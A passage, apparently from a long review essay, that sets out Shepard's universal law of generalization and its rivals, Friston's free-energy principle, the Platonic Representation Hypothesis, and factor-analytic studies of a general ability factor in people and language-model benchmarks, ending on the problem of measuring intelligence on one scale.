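If people identify each of two tones correctly 80 percent of the time and otherwise mistake it for the other, G is 0.25. A statistical method then arranges the stimuli as points in a space with few dimensions, so that pairs with a lower G lie further apart. The method uses only the order of the G values, so it doesn't assume an exponential curve. Ten stimuli form 45 pairs, but it takes only 20 numbers to specify their positions on a flat map, so the order of the pairs largely determines the map. The researchers can then plot G against distance to see the shape of the curve.

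Shepard found that many sets of data fit an approximately exponential curve when distance is measured in one of two ways. For dimensions that people perceive together, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour, the straight-line distance fits. For dimensions that people can attend to separately, such as size and angle, the sum of the differences fits. Two stimuli that differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on the other are 5 apart by the first measure and 7 apart by the second. Animal studies also support the law, including Ken Cheng's 2000 study of how honeybees generalize from one place to another.

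Shepard's explanation was that things with an important property, such as being poisonous, fill a region of psychological space. The bird knows one point in the region but not the region's size or position. In one dimension, if a region of width s is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the known point, a second point at distance d from it is also inside with probability 1 − d/s (or 0 if d is greater than s). For a single width, this probability falls in a straight line until it reaches 0, but averaged over different widths it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If the width is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the probability is 0.7 at a distance of 1, 0.4 at 2 and 0.25 at 5. The average is exactly exponential if the prior for widths falls exponentially and the bird allows for wide regions being more likely to include any given point.

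*Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) points out that the result therefore depends on the prior for sizes. Shepard thought evolution might have given animals a suitable one. His theory also predicts that the curve changes with experience. According to *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017), Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the theory in 2001 to learners who have seen several examples, and showed that generalization should narrow as examples accumulate, as it does in people. Three poisonous butterflies that look nearly identical suggest a small region, because a large one would probably have produced more variety.

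Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, built the theory into a neural network. Their work shows that a network can generalize as the theory describes, but not that networks trained for other purposes do so.

### Rival explanations of the same curve

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi wanted a version of the law for things such as melodies, which don't fit into a space with a few dimensions. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (2003), they defined the distance between two items as the length of the shortest program that turns the representation of one into that of the other. If someone mistakes a for b with probability p, and a program can calculate such probabilities, then a code can specify b, given a, in about log₂(1/p) bits. Few confusions have much shorter descriptions, so the distance is usually close to log₂(1/p), which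 makes p close to 2^(−distance).

This result is very general, but it tells us little about minds. It would hold for a creature with any computable pattern of confusions, and nobody can calculate the distance exactly.

Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), gave an explanation that is easier to test. He treated perception as a communication channel that can carry only a limited amount of information, and asked which errors the channel should make to keep their total cost as low as possible. In the best channel, the probability of perceiving y when x is present is proportional to

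q(y) × e^(s × L(x, y))

where L is the cost of mistaking x for y, q(y) is how often the channel produces y overall, and s is a negative number that depends on the channel's capacity. When we put these probabilities into Shepard's formula for G, the q's cancel. If the cost is the same in both directions and correct answers cost nothing, G = e^(s × L), which is Shepard's law with cost in place of distance.

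Sims's model fitted nine published experiments on tastes, colours, musical timbres and other stimuli, with a typical error of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. He estimated the penalty for each error from the same confusions that the model had to fit, which makes the close fit less impressive. His other tests are more convincing. In an experiment in which people identified spoken consonants at six levels of noise, he predicted how steep the curve would be at each level without adjusting any further constants. In another, participants lost more points for overestimating the loudness of a tone than for underestimating it, and their confusions became lopsided too. Shepard's version doesn't predict this asymmetry, because its distances are the same in both directions.

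Sims also tested JPEG, an image format that saves space by replacing some pixels with slightly different ones. He could read from JPEG's design how heavily it penalizes each substitution, instead of having to estimate this, and its substitutions followed an exponential curve too. This is good evidence for his explanation over Shepard's, because JPEG has no beliefs about which things share a property such as being poisonous. It also counts against treating the curve as a law of intelligence, since JPEG doesn't learn anything.

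Frank (2018) thinks that even Sims assumed more than he needed, as he explains in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*. If adding one unit to a distance always cuts generalization by the same proportion, whether the distance was 1 or 5, the curve must be exponential, whatever produced it. Frank considers this constant proportion inevitable for any reasonable perceptual scale, and in *The Price equation program* (2018) he calls the other details "superfluous" for explaining the curve's form.

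If Frank is right, the law may describe our measuring scales more than minds. The exceptions to the law add to this worry, because Frank notes that many of them follow a Gaussian curve, e^(−d²), which becomes exponential if distance is redefined as d². Shepard's requirements rule out this redefinition, since he assumed that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances of the two short steps add up to 2, while the squared distance of the direct route is 4.

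The law is easiest to test when distances and generalization are measured from different data. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2024) reports a test of this kind that compared 390,819 generalization judgments with 214,200 separate similarity judgments for three sets of natural images. The results strongly supported the law and showed that it isn't limited to the simple tones and shapes used in most earlier experiments.

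### Friston's free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle that is meant to cover perception, action and learning together. It applies to anything with a boundary, in the sense that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the thing's senses and actions. Friston argues that if such a thing persists, it behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy:

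F = log(1/p(o)) + D

Here o is the animal's sensory input and p(o) is the probability the animal's model of the world assigned to it. The first term, called surprise, is therefore the animal's log loss. D measures how far the animal's beliefs about the causes of o are from those its model implies, and is zero when they match.

For example, an animal hears a rustle. Before the sound, its model gave a 10 percent chance that a predator was nearby and a 90 percent chance that there was only wind. A predator would cause a rustle 80 percent of the time and wind alone 20 percent. The rustle therefore had a probability of 26 percent, so its surprise is 1.94 bits. If the animal still thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a predator, F is 2.12 bits. If it raises its estimate to 31 percent, as the model implies, D becomes zero and F falls to 1.94 bits. On this account, perception means adjusting beliefs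 to reduce D.

Beliefs can't reduce the surprise of a past observation, but actions can change what the senses detect next. If a person's model gives a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees, a reading of 35 is very surprising, and shivering or putting on a coat will bring the reading back up. AIXI receives a reward separately from its predictions, whereas in Friston's theory the predictions also serve as goals. Learning is a slower change to the model itself. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) worked through the mathematics of one version that a brain might plausibly implement and built a simple agent that uses it.

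The principle that animals minimise surprise seems to imply that they should stay in a dark, silent room. The usual answer is that a hungry animal's model predicts food, so an empty room would soon become surprising. This is coherent, but the same reasoning can explain any behaviour. If the animal stayed, one could say that its model predicted darkness. Critics conclude that no observation could refute the principle.

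Defenders, including Friston, accept much of this. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) presents the principle as "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. To calculate a ball's path from least action, a physicist has to add the details of the particular throw. Similarly, the free-energy principle can't be false as mathematics, but a claim that it describes a particular class of real things might be false.

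This reply is fair, but it means that the testable claims come from the particular models. If a model of how rats explore a maze fails, researchers will replace that model and keep the principle. If it succeeds, that should count mainly as evidence for the model, since another model that obeys the same principle might have failed.

Researchers also dispute which real things meet the principle's conditions. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), derived the theory step by step for a simple class of random systems and found that the conditions hold only in a narrow range of cases. They also found conflicting interpretations of some of its assumptions. A reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), concedes that their mathematics is correct but denies that it invalidates the principle, and argues that further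 work is needed to clarify what kind of tools the principle offers. Even *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a tutorial meant to present the theory in its best light, describes the unresolved difficulties as substantial. For now, the principle is better described as a framework for building models than as an established law.

### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

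*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside; here, pictures and text are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026) that vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

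A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. Two networks' coordinates are unrelated, so Huh and colleagues compared which points were neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The score is the average fraction of the ten that the lists share. It would be 1 if the two models arranged the pairs identically and about 0.01 by chance.

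Better language models had higher similarity scores with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also resembled each other more. But the highest score between vision and language models was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

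They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation if there is one, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world where each event produces exactly one picture and one caption. A certain kind of learner, which learns to recognise which observations occur close together, ends up measuring similarity as

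log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

apart from an added constant. If pictures of rain and umbrellas occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, then so do the captions, and both learners will give the pair a similarity of 3 (with logarithms to base 2). In real data, however, a caption such as "a red car" fits countless pictures, and it is hard to see what picture would express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

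### What the agreement consists of

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. Networks with more numbers per layer score higher on measures that use all the distances at once. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers that could match by chance.

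To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, recalculated the similarity each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour measure. With more capable language models, the networks matched more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

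*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global ones also depended on numerical distances. The researchers therefore connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, and counted the links that two networks had in common. This global measure also rose with ability after the correction, but the rise flattened out when the lengths of the links had to match closely as well. So the agreement extends beyond close neighbours, but it is about which items are related, not their precise geometry.

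A more serious criticism is that 1,024 pictures are too few. The nearest neighbours in such a small set may not be very similar, and two networks can agree only because there are no closer matches. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same conditions, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

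Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow in proportion to the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. More detailed captions helped, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

They also repeated the original test with newer language models, 55 models in all. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with vision models no longer rose with ability as before and appeared to level off. When they used the original measures of language prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued. This weakens the hypothesis as a forecast, though the vision models stayed the same, and better ones might allow more agreement.

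### A shared world or shared training data?

Two networks trained on the same data may agree only because they pick up the same quirks in it. Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence that networks reflect a shared world, since the vision models are trained only on images and the language models only on text. But both kinds of data come largely from the internet, where people write about the same subjects they choose to photograph.

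In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their examples. In nearly every case, more overlap made the networks more alike. In another experiment, all the networks saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits but learned to label different features of them, such as the shape or the digit. Networks with more similar tasks also became more alike, and the effect was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped. This is good evidence that shared data can cause convergence, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement between large models is due to shared data.

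Studies of language models also point to other causes of similarity between models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a model's architectural family predicted its similarity to other models better than its developer or data source did. Three of the four models clearly grouped words on related topics, but only one clearly grouped synonyms that look different. Words on the same topic often occur together in text, so this pattern fits an explanation based on training-data statistics better than one based on meaning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that networks with random parameters got higher CKA scores than trained ones. This result is a further reason to distrust uncorrected CKA scores, and it suggests that architecture alone produces some of the similarity.

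The average agreement between vision and language models also depends on which pictures researchers test. Hosseini, Cheung and Fedorenko (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, found up to twice as much agreement on pictures that different vision models represented alike as on pictures that they represented differently.

Nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data from those of a shared world in large models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which supports the hypothesis, calls this an open question. The two explanations are also hard to tell apart in principle. For example, umbrellas and rain occur together in text partly because they occur together in the world. A better test would use data that people hadn't selected, such as pictures from automatic cameras. Even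 then, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, agreement between models wouldn't be enough to show that they represent a single underlying reality.

### Which claims these proposals would support

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a version of the convergence claim, and the evidence so far supports it for broad categories. The hypothesis can't also be evidence for the optimum claim, because the argument about larger networks assumes that a best representation exists. Shepard's law would support a claim similar to the regularity claim, that one formula holds for many species and senses, but it relates generalization to distance rather than performance to resources. Sims's version is closer to the regularity claim because the capacity of the channel determines how steep the curve is.

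If Friston is right, each agent has an optimum, because its beliefs can do no better than match what its own model implies. That optimum is relative to the model, much as AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior, so a bacterium and a physicist could both be optimal by their own models. None of these proposals would support the single-quantity claim either. Two networks could have identical representations and still differ in how well they use them. *Convergence Without Understanding* describes language models that agree in their representations but disagree in their reasoning.

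## Whether abilities reduce to one general factor

The oldest evidence for the single-quantity claim comes from mental tests. Since Spearman's work on school marks in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look as different as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. They call this pattern the positive manifold and measure it with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of human tests, and cites similar findings from many cultures and from orangutans, dogs and deer.

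### How to extract a general factor

Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and map reading. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and map reading at 0.63, and arithmetic and map reading at 0.56. Spearman's explanation was that each score has two parts:

score on a test = λ × g + e

Here g is the person's general ability, and λ is the test's loading, or how strongly the score depends on g. The remainder e covers luck and any skill that only this test requires. If we scale g and the scores to have the same spread, and the remainders are uncorrelated with g and with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce the three correlations exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

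We can calculate each test's loading from the correlations. For vocabulary, we multiply its correlations with the other two tests and divide by the correlation between those two. The result, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, is the square of vocabulary's loading and the share of the variance in vocabulary scores (a measure of how much people differ) that g accounts for. The shares for the three tests are 81, 64 and 49 percent, or 65 percent on average. Ilić and Gignac put the figure at 40 to 50 percent for real collections of human tests.

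The perfect fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings are enough to match almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If its loading is 0.6, the model requires it to correlate with the other three tests at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. A different loading would raise or lower all three correlations by the same proportion, so correlations in any other ratio would be evidence against a single factor.

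Many studies of AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores with the most variance. There is always a first component, so the important result is how much of the variance it accounts for. With five unrelated tests and plenty of data, it accounts for about 20 percent. If every pair of the five tests correlates at 0.5, it accounts for 60 percent.

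### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. He pictured the mind as many small, independent elements, with each test drawing on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 10,000 elements, of which vocabulary uses 8,100, arithmetic 6,400 and map reading 4,900, and a test score is the total strength of the elements used. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 5,184 elements by chance. Their correlation is that number divided by the square root of 8,100 × 6,400, which gives 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 and 0.56 for the other two pairs. Spearman's model fits these scores perfectly, even though the elements are independent of one another.

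In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary gets more out of reading, which enlarges the vocabulary further. Suppose two abilities start from unrelated talents, and the final level of each equals its own talent plus a quarter of the other ability's final level. The two levels will then correlate at 0.47, about the average correlation between tests of human abilities.

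Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Spearman's. They think that very different tests use some of the same processes, such as the control of attention, alongside processes specific to each kind of test. Someone with weak control of attention will then do badly on many tests, whatever their specific skills. But there are several such shared processes, and different tests use different combinations of them, so the general factor is a by-product of the overlap.

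Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two meanings of g: a statistical regularity in test scores, which is well established, and a single mental capacity that causes the regularity. According to the three theories above, no such capacity exists. Their supporters can still accept that g predicts school results, job performance and health, and that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Similarly, a consumer price index is useful even though it only summarises the prices of goods like bread and petrol and does not cause them.

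### Layers of ability

A single factor doesn't fully describe human scores either, because similar tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict. The standard model is now the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which has three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as quantitative reasoning. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), knowledge of one's culture, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. The general factor is at the top and accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities.

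For example, if every test has a loading of 0.8 on its broad ability, and every broad ability has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, two tests of fluid reasoning will correlate at 0.64, but a test of fluid reasoning and one of memory will correlate at only 0.41. John Horn, the second of the three psychologists in the model's name, never accepted the general factor at the top. Even those who accept it need both g and the broad abilities to describe a person properly.

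### Factor studies of language models

The same methods work on AI if language models replace people and benchmarks replace tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied them to results from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The fit was poor, as they expected with so few language models, but a second method that works better on small samples produced similar groups.

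Ilić and Gignac used a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-copies, which cut the entries from 3,862 to 591. They had expected the structure used to describe human intelligence, with four broad abilities under a general factor, but fitting it produced some negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading fit the data acceptably.

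Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Two newer studies also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed widely used benchmarks, and Krakauer analysed five that cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

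| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82 percent for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 percent for the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80 percent for the first component, 97 for the first three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 percent for one factor |
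| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 percent for the first component |

The results of Burnell and colleagues conflict with the others less than they seem to. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so one could place a general factor above the three, as in the human model. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which could be due to chance in a sample of 29. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to unmet preconditions for this kind of analysis. One precondition is that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

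The choice of tests may also partly explain why the general factor looks stronger in models than in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests. They also point out that models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions and give very reliable scores. When they used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still well above the human figure.

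Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has looked for further dimensions in a wider range of benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at agentic tasks, in which they carry out many steps on their own, but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This small gap is good evidence that the common dimension, whatever its cause, extends well beyond any one subject.

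### An index with one number per model

Epoch AI now combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average wouldn't work. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, new benchmarks are too hard for old models, and few models have taken the same set. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

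expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If its ability is one unit higher, it should score 73 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95 percent on one with a slope of 3.

A fitting program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models share benchmarks with each of them.

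The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Expected scores stay the same if 10 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The size of the steps between models also depends on modelling assumptions, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out.

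Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.7, with a 90 percent interval of 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scores 144.6, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.1. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

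### How much one number predicts

Ho and colleagues grant that no single number can capture everything a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. On average, their expected scores account for 71 percent of the variation in the real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. But they don't say that they kept any of these scores out of the fit, so the figures may only show how well the formula describes the data it was fitted to. The errors also follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than expected on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

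Ho and colleagues separately compared ability with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models, and kept the rest for checking. Ability accounted for 85 percent of the variation, while single benchmarks with enough data typically accounted for 62 percent. The index did well, but the test was easy because the models span several years. Epoch AI itself cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a measure that simply rises with time will do fairly well.

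Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI Cartography*, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They fitted factor models to some of the answers and used them to predict others. With a single general factor, the predicted probability of being correct was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 90 percent of pairs. Adding a specific factor for each benchmark raised this to 95 percent, halving the errors. Six separate factors with no general factor also reached 95 percent, but they described the correlations between benchmarks less well. So a general factor is most useful for predicting a model's results on a benchmark it hasn't taken. Once we have some of its answers on a benchmark, we can predict the rest mostly from those.

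Ruan and colleagues used several components of ability instead of one. They report that they could precisely predict GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks using only results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and that programming ability contributed most to that performance. An overall average would not have shown the importance of programming.

A single number is also least reliable at the top of the ranking, where people care about it most. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor after allowing for size, tuning and who had submitted them. About 90 percent of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1 percent.

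### Compression as a measure of ability

If models share one main dimension, log loss might already measure it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing models' benchmark scores with the number of bits per character they needed to compress text. The relation was close to a straight line, with correlations of −0.95 for TriviaQA (general knowledge), −0.89 for MMLU, −0.88 for HellaSwag (common sense), and between −0.9 and −1 for each programming benchmark. The correlations are negative because better models need fewer bits. Huang and colleagues call the relation a universal principle.

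This is strong evidence that loss tracks benchmark scores, and it partly fills the gap between scaling laws and abilities, but it is weaker evidence for a principle. HellaSwag has four options per question, so every sufficiently weak model scores about 25 percent, however badly it compresses, and the line flattens there. The correlation also depends on the choice of text. When Huang and colleagues had the models compress textbooks instead of web pages, the size of the correlation with MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, rose from 0.89 to 0.93. A measure of pure general ability wouldn't depend on the subject of the text. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) also questions whether a relation found for ordinary language carries over to code, which has strict rules and no ambiguity.

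Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, correlated positively with reasoning performance (0.44) but negatively with language modelling performance (−0.50). This tuning trains a model to give useful answers rather than to continue text in the way typical of the internet. The model's loss on ordinary text can therefore rise even as it becomes more capable, so loss is a safer guide to ability among models with the same kind of training.

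### A common ability or more of everything?

In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate strongly with arithmetic skill, and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Intelligence tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Most factor studies of AI pool models of different sizes and release dates, so the general factor they find may partly reflect how models improve with size and over time.

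Krakauer removed the effect of release date by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model's score was above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore can't fully explain the correlations. But models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and training.

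Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The average correlation among 19 difficult tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of the number of parameters, which is still about as high as the human average. Size also accounted for only 47 percent of the variation in the dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, which corresponds to 29 percent of the variation.

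The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of growth, however, because it leaves out the training data. Ruan and colleagues used training compute, which depends on both. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. So among models with the same recipe, the general factor is very nearly a measure of training compute.

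Kearns also found that the number of large factors depends on the scale used for the scores. With ordinary percentages, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then used a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom, so that an improvement from 98 to 99 percent counts about as much as one from 50 to 67. On that scale the dominant factor split into two, with 41 and 37 percent, even though this analysis didn't take the number of parameters into account. Neither scale is obviously right, so the first factor's share isn't a fixed property of the models.

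Some of the evidence against a general factor is no better. Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent for those from September 2024 on. But the first group had eight models and the second only four, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. He also reports that after he removed the first component, most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation under the general factor. Most of that negative correlation arises because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component. What remains of a model's five scores therefore adds up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on others. With equal weights and equal spreads,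 the average correlation has to be −0.25. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative. These included competition mathematics with advanced science, and school mathematics with programming.

A general factor could also arise in machines without any common ability. In Eric Michaud and colleagues' theory of scaling laws, networks learn separate skills in order, starting with those used most often. If this is right and every network follows the same order, a larger network would have all the skills of a smaller one and some more. The number of skills a network had learned would then predict its score on every test. Factor analysis would find a very strong general factor, even though no skill helped with any other.

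If all the scores depended on one ability, improving it should raise all of them. Increasing a model's size comes close to doing this. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models scored much higher on the general factor, while size had little effect on the benchmark-specific factors, except the one for an exam-style test of knowledge. Models tuned for chat, by contrast, had a large advantage on the factor specific to following instructions but tended to do worse on the one specific to "soft reasoning", which involves problems such as murder mysteries. Together with Burnell and colleagues' finding on instruction tuning, this suggests that the abilities improve together mainly because developers scale up everything at once.

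These comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways, and most of the models are several generations old. Researchers could separate the two explanations better by training copies of one model for the same additional amount, each on a different subject, and testing them all on subjects that none of the extra training covered. If extra mathematics made a model better at law and chemistry, and extra law made it better at chemistry and mathematics, that would be evidence of a common ability. If each copy improved only at its own subject, the general factor would summarise how much the model had learned.

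## Arguments against measuring intelligence on one scale

Factor analysis ranks models by a general factor and shows that different tests roughly agree on the ranking. This doesn't settle whether intelligence comes in amounts, as length and weight do. Critics object that a ranking doesn't give amounts, that the tests measure skill when they should measure learning, that no system is general enough to justify a general score, and that averages hide serious weaknesses.

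### From a ranking to a scale

The measurement argument has three premises:

1. Test results tell us which of two systems did better.
2. We can stretch or squeeze parts of the scale without changing the order, and it will fit the ranking just as well.
3. Claims about amounts, such as "twice as intelligent" or "progress is speeding up", can become true or false when we do this.

A ranking alone can't support claims about amounts. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. An IQ gives a person's position relative to a reference group, and nobody has said what it would mean for an IQ of 140 to be twice an IQ of 70. The essay takes its standard for a real quantity from the psychologist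 Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that amounts of such a quantity must add up, as two metres and one metre make three. He complained that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental abilities without first checking that the abilities add up in this way.

Chess shows how much can depend on the scale. As the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, the Elo ratings of chess players are logarithms of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, and ignore draws:

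| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91 percent |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99 percent |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9 percent |

For the same chess games, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially and the chance of winning levels off. Ord complains that some papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when the difference may come only from the choice of scale.

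Some claims stay true when the scale changes, such as which of two systems scores higher. Ord adds that if a measure would reach infinity by a certain date, so would its logarithm. But infinity on one scale can be an ordinary finite value on another. If a system makes one error in 10 tasks, later one in 1,000 and finally none, its average number of tasks per error goes from 10 to 1,000 to infinity, while its accuracy goes from 90 percent to 99.9 to 100.

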